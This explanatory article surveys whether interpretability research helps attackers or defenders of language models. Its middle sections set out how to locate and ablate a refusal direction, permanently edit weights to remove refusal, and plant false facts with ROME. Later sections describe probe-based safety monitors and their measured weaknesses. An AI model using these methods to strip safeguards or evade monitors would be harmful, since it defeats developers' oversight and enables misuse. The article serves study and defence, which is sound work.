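# Dual use of interpretability research: does understanding a model's internals help attackers more than defenders?

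## What interpretability finds inside a language model, and who can use it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what information a neural network represents, where it represents it, and how it produces its output. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that traces internal computations and tests them by intervening on them, deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of this work aims to make models safer by detecting and correcting dangerous behaviour that tests of their outputs would miss. But researchers can also find and change what governs a model's refusal to help with harmful requests, and so can anyone else able to apply their methods. This makes the research "dual-use", a term long used in biosecurity and export control for technology that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes.

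### Weights, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes this prediction using its weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every user. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

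Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers, usually thousands of them) that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving aside a rescaling step:

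h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. The attention module moves information between tokens, so the vector for a pronoun can gain information about the noun it refers to. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately and often retrieves stored facts. Each layer only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token's vector plus the contributions of the layers so far. A researcher can therefore split the stream into these contributions, or change it at one layer and observe the effect on later layers.

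A single neuron, which is one number among a model's activations, often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which a concept or behaviour varies.

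Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponded to the concept "French text". If the activations for a token are (5, 0), their projection onto the direction is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding the direction twice gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the projection to 5. Subtracting it three times gives (3.2, −2.4), whose projection is 0. This removes the concept from the vector and leaves the component at right angles to the direction unchanged.

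The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all concepts correspond to directions, and the weak form holds that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that researchers have had to describe as curved surfaces or as interactions between several subspaces. They also warn that a direction that controls a behaviour, such as the one researchers have found for refusal, may not be the only place where the model represents that behaviour. A defender monitoring that direction, or an attacker removing it, may therefore miss other representations of the same behaviour.

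### Reading, steering and editing

Once researchers have located a concept in a model, the simplest thing they can do is read it with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations and outputs a score. To build a probe, researchers record activations on labelled examples and train the classifier, often by logistic regression, to predict the label. Early probes predicted parts of speech. Training a probe on prompts labelled harmful or harmless produces a detector of harmful intent, which a company can run as a monitor.

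A probe finds only what someone decided to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't require that choice in advance. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and people then label each direction, or "feature", by the text on which it is active. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Safety*, give the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" published by the AI company Anthropic as an example, but they consider the discovery of features for deception, bias and dangerous content more valuable. Information that a probe can extract, or a feature with a convincing label, may play no part in what the model does next, so researchers follow up by intervening.

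Steering is one such intervention. It involves adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, to change the model's behaviour. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers used a linear probe to find vectors that promoted toxic output in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They subtracted these vectors while the model was generating text, and it produced less toxic language without a loss of quality. The vectors could also be added, and Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors can induce harmful behaviour as easily as they can suppress it.

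Unlike steering, which lasts only while someone keeps applying it, an edit to a model's weights is permanent and carries over to any copy of the edited model. A model asked to complete a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands will normally answer "Seattle". Meng and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, located the components that store this kind of fact and changed only their weights, so that the model could answer "Paris" instead. A developer can use the same method to correct an outdated fact or to plant a false one.

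None of these tools is fully reliable. Steering vectors derived from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, and they fail without any error message. A model may also compensate when researchers disable one of its components, so locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. Developers therefore train it further to answer as an assistant and to decline certain requests. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they prefer. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline requests such as one for help with a weapon. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights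 as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so interpretability researchers can look for it there.

A jailbreak, broadly, is any method that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreaks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), formally defines jailbreaks that work through the prompt. The attacker transforms a harmful request P into a disguised request T(P), the model responds, and a judge decides whether the response fulfils the intent of P, without seeing T(P), which might look innocent. The attack success rate, the standard measure in this literature, is the share of harmful test requests on which an attack obtains compliance. Xu and colleagues object that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, and that a high rate may not reproduce from one run to the next.

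*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines a jailbreak as an attack that manipulates only the prompt and leaves the weights fixed, while *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) also counts direct interference with weights and activations. The broader definition is a better fit for a question about model internals, because the narrow one would exclude the attacks that rely most on interpretability.

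### Attackers, defenders and their access

An attacker may misuse a model by getting harmful help that its developer trained it to withhold, or may corrupt it, for example by planting false facts in a model that other people then use. Whether someone is an attacker depends partly on their purpose, so a researcher who removes refusal from a private copy of a model to study it is not an attacker, even though an attacker might use the same technique.

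The defenders are a more mixed group, including the developer who trains the model, the host who runs it for customers, the auditor who examines it for others, and the user who relies on it. Shi and colleagues report a proposal for third-party audits in three stages, covering the developer's governance, the model itself, and then the applications built on it. Interpretability could contribute most at the second stage, but only if the auditor has access to the model's internals.

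Who can use interpretability findings depends on the type of model. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model is reachable only through its developer's service. People with white-box access can read or change a model's weights and activations, while those with black-box access see only inputs and outputs. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) pairs black-box attacks with commercial services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and white-box attacks with downloadable models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes an intermediate group, grey-box attackers, who see partial signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to each token.

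| Who has white-box access? | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, to its own copy |
| Host | Only if the developer shares the weights | Yes |
| Outside auditor | Only if the developer grants it | Yes |
| User | No | Yes, when running a copy |
| Attacker | No, short of theft or an insider | Yes |

The people who can apply interpretability to a closed model are mostly defenders, while anyone can apply it to an open-weight model. An attacker who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can also leave out any monitor that a developer or host would have attached. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* presents guards placed before and after a model as a defence in both black-box and white-box settings, but these guards can work only where someone other than the attacker operates the system.

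White-box access is different from interpretability. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output, and use an algorithm to search for a prompt that works. The attacker can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples of compliance. Both methods require the weights but no understanding of what they represent. A successful attack on an open-weight model therefore does not show that insight into the model contributed anything beyond access. Comparisons between papers also need care, because Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from what their white-box attacker may do, while *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* includes it.

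### Two questions that share the label "dual use"

Whether interpretability helps attackers more than defenders is often confused with whether it speeds up AI capabilities more than alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Bereska and Gavves (2024) separate the two questions in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They treat faster capabilities as one possible harm and reserve "dual-use" for techniques such as fine-grained editing, which can delete dangerous knowledge from a model or serve censorship. Other writers use the term differently. In *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, Hobbhahn argues that interpretability tools, used correctly, improve alignment much more than capabilities and so reduce the risks of dual use. Despite the title, his argument is about the pace of AI development and does not settle whether interpretability helps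 jailbreakers more than developers.

The evidence on whether interpretability research advances capabilities is mixed. Bereska and Gavves say that it historically had little effect, but they list recent exceptions, including new architectures inspired by the study of induction heads (pairs of attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text). They also list scaling laws, which are a weak example because they relate a model's performance to its size and training data and can be found without examining its internals. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses one of the new architectures. Its author expects the two papers it covers to have little effect on the arrival of advanced AI, but became more worried about publishing interpretability research in general. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits the study of attention mechanisms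 with many fundamental improvements to models and counts this in the field's favour.

Commenters on the forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* were just as divided. One argued, in effect, that publishing helps interpretability researchers more than capabilities researchers because there are far fewer of them. Another replied that current interpretability barely advances capabilities because it yields so little insight, and that tools good enough to matter for alignment would matter about as much for capabilities.

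Interpretability research can help attackers without advancing AI capabilities, and vice versa. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable, but it makes its existing capabilities available to more people. A more efficient architecture doesn't particularly help someone trying to jailbreak a model. The people to worry about also differ. The concern about capabilities is with the laboratories that build AI, while attacks come from anyone who wants to misuse or corrupt a finished model. The discussion below focuses on the contest between attackers and defenders.

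### Three positions

Barez and colleagues call the techniques of mechanistic interpretability "inherently dual-use" and compare them with red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They say that advances help both attackers and defenders understand and influence a model. This leaves open which side gains more. In 2025, *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, still listed the role of interpretability in defending language models against attack as a research question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the question of how researchers can communicate their results in a way that minimises the risk of misuse.

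One view is that interpretability helps attackers, because they can use it to find which parts of a model to suppress. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this among the risks of general-purpose AI and gives the example of someone turning down neurons that encode safety-related features. The opposing view is that interpretability favours defenders, because they can use knowledge of internals to build monitors, run audits and make repairs, and because almost no one else can use it on closed models. A third view is that it changes little, since most known jailbreaks need only prompts, anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model without understanding it, and defenders rely mainly on training.

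## The case that it helps attackers: how refusal was located and switched off

A researcher who finds what makes a model refuse has also found what an attacker would need to remove. On this view, research into how models work will lead to attacks even when the researchers don't intend it. The two well-documented examples come from an image model in 2021 and chat models in 2024.

### A handwritten label on an apple

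CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, scores how well text matches an image, so it can classify a photograph by picking the best match from a list of labels. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of its individual neurons respond to a concept in almost any form, including one for Spider-Man. OpenAI's 2021 post announcing the study, which has the same title, explains that text inside an image can often control these neurons, making the model easy to attack. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. In another, dollar signs in a picture of a poodle activated a neuron for finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

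According to the study's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed researching attacks with written words, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked. So some understanding of the mechanism came before the attack, but it may not have been necessary, since anyone could have found the weakness by showing CLIP a labelled apple. How badly CLIP failed is also debatable, because a picture of an apple with "iPod" written on it fits both labels and CLIP had to choose one.

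Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average, and research that traced the effect to specialised attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. Defenders can use that kind of finding too. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), researchers located the circuits through which text interferes with recognition, and disabling them made the model classify labelled objects more accurately. This repair requires access to the model's internals, which an attacker who writes misleading text with a pen doesn't need.

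### From a refusal circuit to a refusal direction

The strongest evidence for the attackers' case comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to their first post about the project, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they began by looking for the "refusal circuit", the set of neurons and attention heads that together make a model refuse, and not for a jailbreak. They found the circuit's rough outlines but learned little from them, so they looked for a direction instead. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful requests all produce the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses whenever this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

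Others had come close to this. According to the post, Zou and colleagues found directions for harmfulness in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and adding one of them raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had steered a model towards and away from refusal in multiple-choice questions, but could not stop it from refusing when it wrote its own answers.

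Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, or weights. Their developers had used different kinds of safety training, so a result that held for all 13 was unlikely to be a quirk of one company's method.

To find the direction, the researchers recorded each model's activations on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

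difference = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging cancels out much of what varies from one request to the next, and subtracting removes what the two sets have in common, leaving the main way they differ. In a model with only two numbers in its residual stream, the average might be (4, 3) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is then (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1, r = (0.6, 0.8). In a real model, this calculation gives a different vector at each layer, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

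The calculation doesn't show what the direction means. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience, but they accept that it might represent "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a later study by Petrov, who chose harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones and found no direction that worked.

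### Removing the direction and adding it

Directional ablation subtracts from the activations whatever component they have along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Here x is the vector of activations, and r·x is its projection onto r. With r = (0.6, 0.8) again and x = (5, 2), the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, and 4.6 times r is (2.76, 3.68). Subtracting this from x gives x′ = (2.24, −1.68). The projection of x′ onto r is 0.6 × 2.24 + 0.8 × (−1.68) = 0, so nothing is left along r.

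How much ablation subtracts depends on the activation. If x had been (4, −3), its projection onto r would have been 0, and ablation would not have changed x. This helps explain why a model can stop refusing and keep most of its other abilities. Steering with a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, and Arditi and colleagues found that it disturbed the models' ordinary text more than ablation did.

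They tested removal on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They scored each answer twice, once for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate model that judged whether the answer was unsafe. They needed the second score because a model can avoid those phrases and still write nothing harmful. The models refused nearly every request before the direction was ablated, but afterward they refused far less often and produced unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, declined to write a defamatory article about a US president before the ablation and wrote it afterward.

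In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. Unlike a probe's score, these two tests show that the direction affects what the model does, which an attacker needs to know.

Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study an existing jailbreak, in which an attacker appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The study tested only one string in one small model, so the result may not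 explain other jailbreaks. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers with access to a model could use knowledge of its refusal mechanism to find prompts that don't trigger it.

### A permanent edit and how well it worked

Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights so that the model never writes the refusal direction into its residual stream. They prove that this is equivalent to ablating the direction in the activations. Unlike fine-tuning, the older way to remove refusal, the edit needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and they put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. They argue that this barely changes the risk from open-weight models, because fine-tuning already worked. The edit matters to the attackers' case because knowledge of the model's internals replaced the training and the examples of harmful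 answers.

They compared the edit with other jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column is for GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a new nonsense string for every request.

| Model | No attack | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt | Prompt-by-prompt optimisation |
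|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |

On Qwen 7B, the edit did about as well as GCG's optimised prompts, with success rates of 79.2% and 79.5%. This favours the edit, because an attacker makes it once for all requests, while GCG has to optimise a new prompt for each one.

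Llama 2 7B is much more resistant with its default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. HarmBench tests each model with its default prompt, and Llama 2's contains explicit safety guidelines. The success rate is only 22.6% with that prompt but 79.9% without it. Someone running a private copy can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure is the better guide to what an attacker with the weights could do.

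It isn't a fair measure of the edit against GCG, however, because the GCG figures include the system prompt. The no-attack figures include it too, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise comes from dropping the system prompt alone. The content of the prompts probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the two families. After further tests, Arditi and colleagues suggest that the families may differ in how they respond to system prompts in general.

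### What the edited models lost

A jailbreak is less useful if it damages the model, so Arditi and colleagues tested each model before and after the edit on MMLU (general and academic knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (math word problems). Llama 3 70B fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Among the largest models of each family, the biggest loss on the three tests was 1.4 points, for Yi 34B on MMLU. Only Yi 34B and Qwen 7B had any result outside the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score.

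TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was an exception. Scores on it fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. This isn't surprising, because many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which a model might have declined to discuss with refusal intact.

Young cites two studies that distinguish an edited model's compliance from its skill. In one, removing a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, edited coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. The edit is therefore most useful to an attacker when the model is already capable of the harmful task.

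Young also found that the losses are not always small. Removal tools typically limit the damage by checking how far an edit shifts the model's predictions for the first token of its answer, but models that passed this check could still lose capability.

### Planting false facts

Attackers can also use interpretability to corrupt a model that other people rely on. The Space Needle edit described earlier used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which depends on first finding where a model stores a fact. Barez and colleagues describe the search, called causal tracing. Researchers run the model on a prompt that draws out the fact and record the activations. They run it again with noise in the input, so that the model no longer gives the answer. Then they restore the recorded activations one component at a time to see which component does most to bring the answer back. That component probably stores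 the fact, and ROME changes only its weights. MEMIT, a method from 2023, extends this approach to many facts at once.

Barez and colleagues give an example of using ROME to repair a model. Someone has planted a backdoor in the model behind a web service, so that it reveals an administrator's password whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger. The defender traces the link between the trigger and the password to one part of the model and edits that part to remove the link. But an attacker could use the same method to insert a false association.

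Better editing methods may increase this risk. ROME and MEMIT had substantial side effects on models' general abilities, which could have alerted someone to the tampering. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced these side effects. Barez and colleagues warn that the more precise an edit is, the more likely it is to cause harm undetected. They recommend controlling who can change a deployed model and keeping it open to audit.

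The evidence that attackers benefit is much weaker for malicious editing than for removing refusal. Barez and colleagues classify malicious editing as a current risk, but they base this on what the methods can do and give no success rates for attacks. An attacker who plants a false fact also needs other people to use the altered model, whereas someone who removes refusal can misuse a private copy immediately.

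### One direction or several

Later researchers have disputed the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. If a model could still refuse after an attacker removed one direction, the case that interpretability helps attackers would be weaker.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones. A cone contains every vector of the form

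λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

and b₁ to bₙ are basis vectors at right angles to one another. With two basis vectors, for example, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. To test the cones, the researchers sampled 256 vectors from each and measured how well ablating them removed refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Refusal therefore isn't one-dimensional in these models. But this is little comfort to a defender, because it means that an attacker has many directions to choose from.

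Removing several refusal directions at once may still help an attacker. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B complied with about 1% of harmful requests before any edit. Ablating the difference between means raised this to 65%. With a different method of finding directions, ablating one gave 77%, three gave 75% and five gave 96%. On the newer Qwen3 4B, ablating the difference between means gave only 51%. As a control, the researchers ablated random directions. Removing as many as ten did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B, and only the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more compliant. So the attack generally works by removing the right directions rather than by damaging the model.

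In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They distinguished 11 kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too incomplete to answer, and of requests that assume the model has a body. They computed a direction for each kind and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

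Even so, adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more often, whether or not the request was harmful. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For instance, one direction made a model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it cite the law.

When Joad and colleagues removed directions instead, the choice of direction mattered more. On a test set that mixed all 11 kinds of refusal, ablating the direction for general safety refusals overturned only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds overturned 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% respectively. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, and they found a small set of sparse autoencoder features that recurred across them. These results complicate the theory more than they hinder the attack,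 because an attacker can still use a single direction, the mixed one. All three models are fairly old and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Evidence also suggests that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

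Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, searched small models for a single direction corresponding to the decision to refuse. SmolLM2 had one, but the Qwen models did not. In Qwen, the best single direction predicted refusal with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no direction could steer refusal. A probe that read all the activations scored about 0.85, so the information was present but spread over several dimensions.

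Kwon's result for Qwen seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues, who found a working direction in every Qwen model they tested. But Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while Kwon looked for what separates refusal from compliance. Both results could be right if the direction found in 2024 at least partly represents harm, as Arditi and colleagues thought possible. An attacker doesn't need to know which interpretation is correct, as long as removing the direction stops the refusals.

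### Whether newer models resist removal

How a model represents refusal depends partly on its training, so developers may be able to make refusal harder to remove. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with varied opening words can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken the ablation attack. The study covers one family of small OLMo models and a fairly small number of English prompts. It also gave the attacker an unusual advantage, since the researchers computed each direction from the same prompts they tested it on.

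Some people who remove refusals believe it's already becoming harder. The developer of a removal method that doesn't use directions says the standard approach works on older models but tends to fail on the latest ones. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models, including Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 2 27B with Gemma 4 31B. Young gave each method the same limited number of attempts on each model, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited model still refused.

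After being edited with direction-based methods, the newer models refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than their older counterparts. With the method that doesn't use directions, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one of these changes, the increase in the OLMo family with direction-based methods, was clearly larger than the variation between runs. In the Gemma family, the newer model kept more refusals overall, but only because of requests for malicious code, and the older model kept more on the public test sets. Young concludes that resistance depends on the pair of models, the method and the number of attempts, and that newer models are not generally harder to edit. An attacker willing to make more attempts might succeed where these edits failed.

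The method without directions weakens the case that interpretability helps attackers, because it optimises the weights without anyone first finding out how the model represents refusal. If it works as well as directional ablation, attackers benefit mainly from having the weights, and the discovery of the refusal direction matters less. In Young's tests, this method held up better than the direction-based ones on the newer Gemma and OLMo models and worse on the newer Qwen model, but it was run only once on each model.

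## The case that it helps defenders: monitoring, auditing and repair from the inside

The argument that interpretability favours defenders predates the publication of the refusal direction. Hobbhahn's *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, which had appeared by October 2022, borrows the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous in order to study it favours attackers, because the work certainly creates the virus but may not lead to a vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses, or better ventilation, protects people without giving anyone a new weapon.

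### Six reasons, and which of them carry over

Hobbhahn gives six reasons to think interpretability is more like the vaccine. He is comparing alignment with capabilities, so some of the reasons don't apply to a contest between defenders and attackers.

He first argues that alignment could use a discovery sooner than capabilities research could. If a tool made neural networks easy to read, people could act on what they learned at once, for example by turning off a dangerous system, while using the same knowledge to build a more capable model would take further work. This argument doesn't carry over to jailbreakers, who have much less left to do, and for refusal the attacker can act sooner than the defender. Once Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction, they could remove refusal from a large model for under $5, while a defender who learned of the direction still had to build something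 with it.

Two of the reasons apply fairly well to interpretability. Its tools work on existing models, so researchers can develop them without creating a new danger. They also work before deployment, so developers, even those of open-weight models, can examine a model during training, when outsiders have no access to it.

Hobbhahn also argues that the tools are general, because ideas developed on one kind of network often work on another. This generality helps attackers as well as defenders. For example, Arditi and colleagues used the same method to find a refusal direction in all thirteen chat models they studied. Hobbhahn adds that defenders could prepare tools in advance and deploy them rapidly, but he considers this reason weak because a network has to exist before anyone can interpret it.

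His last reason is that alignment roughly requires interpretability, while capabilities research does not. Someone trying to improve a model can try things and see whether its scores rise, but someone who suspects a model of hiding its aims can't rely on its behaviour. Jailbreakers can also work by trial and error, but so can many defenders, who can have a second language model read the conversation. This argument therefore applies mainly where a model's behaviour is misleading, which is what auditors worry about.

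Hobbhahn adds that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage, while general methods give them a clearer one. The refusal direction is a specific phenomenon, and the probe is a general method.

### How a probe monitors a model

A linear probe calculates a score for each token:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the vector of activations, w is a list of learned weights (one for each activation), and b is a constant. The monitor flags the request if the score passes a threshold. With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −2 and a threshold of 0, a token with activations (5, 2) scores 4.6 − 2 = 2.6 and triggers the monitor. A token with activations (1, −1) scores −0.2 − 2 = −2.2 and doesn't. The sigmoid function converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.10. Since w is a direction, a defender may be reading much the same direction that an attacker would remove.

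Probes add little computation because the model already computes x to answer the user. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Using a separate model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service.

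### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe catches 99% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful. If the service refused every flagged request, it would refuse about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

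A second check can remove most of these errors. Suppose a slower classifier reads only the 1,099 flagged requests, about one in 900 of the total, and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 94 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining flags are correct. This improvement depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes, because a second classifier that misclassified the same harmless requests would clear few of them. The second check also can't catch harmful requests that the probe missed, so developers set the probe's threshold low and accept more false alarms at the first stage.

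### Anthropic's monitor for weapons requests

Anthropic uses monitors called constitutional classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

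The new version uses a linear probe to watch every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both sides of the conversation. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge each token as it appears. Two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so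 that one odd word couldn't trigger the monitor. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best.

A probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against its best version, which read every layer. That version did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe made different mistakes.

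The researchers also had people attack four complete systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Uses a probe | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | No | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
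| One classifier reading both sides | No | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | No | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Yes | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves computation. Replacing the small first classifier with a probe cut the computation the system needs by a factor of about eight, and Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The evidence that the probe also makes the system harder to break is weaker, because the last three rows are based on only two, five and one vulnerabilities, and the systems didn't all guard the same model. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. But the participants found none for the third system either, and experts outside the bounty programme later did,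 with much effort and automated tools.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's rate of 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when measured against the last-generation system in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The new system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the monitor scored real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of this traffic to the second classifier. At these rates, a million requests would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

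### Google's monitor for cyberattacks

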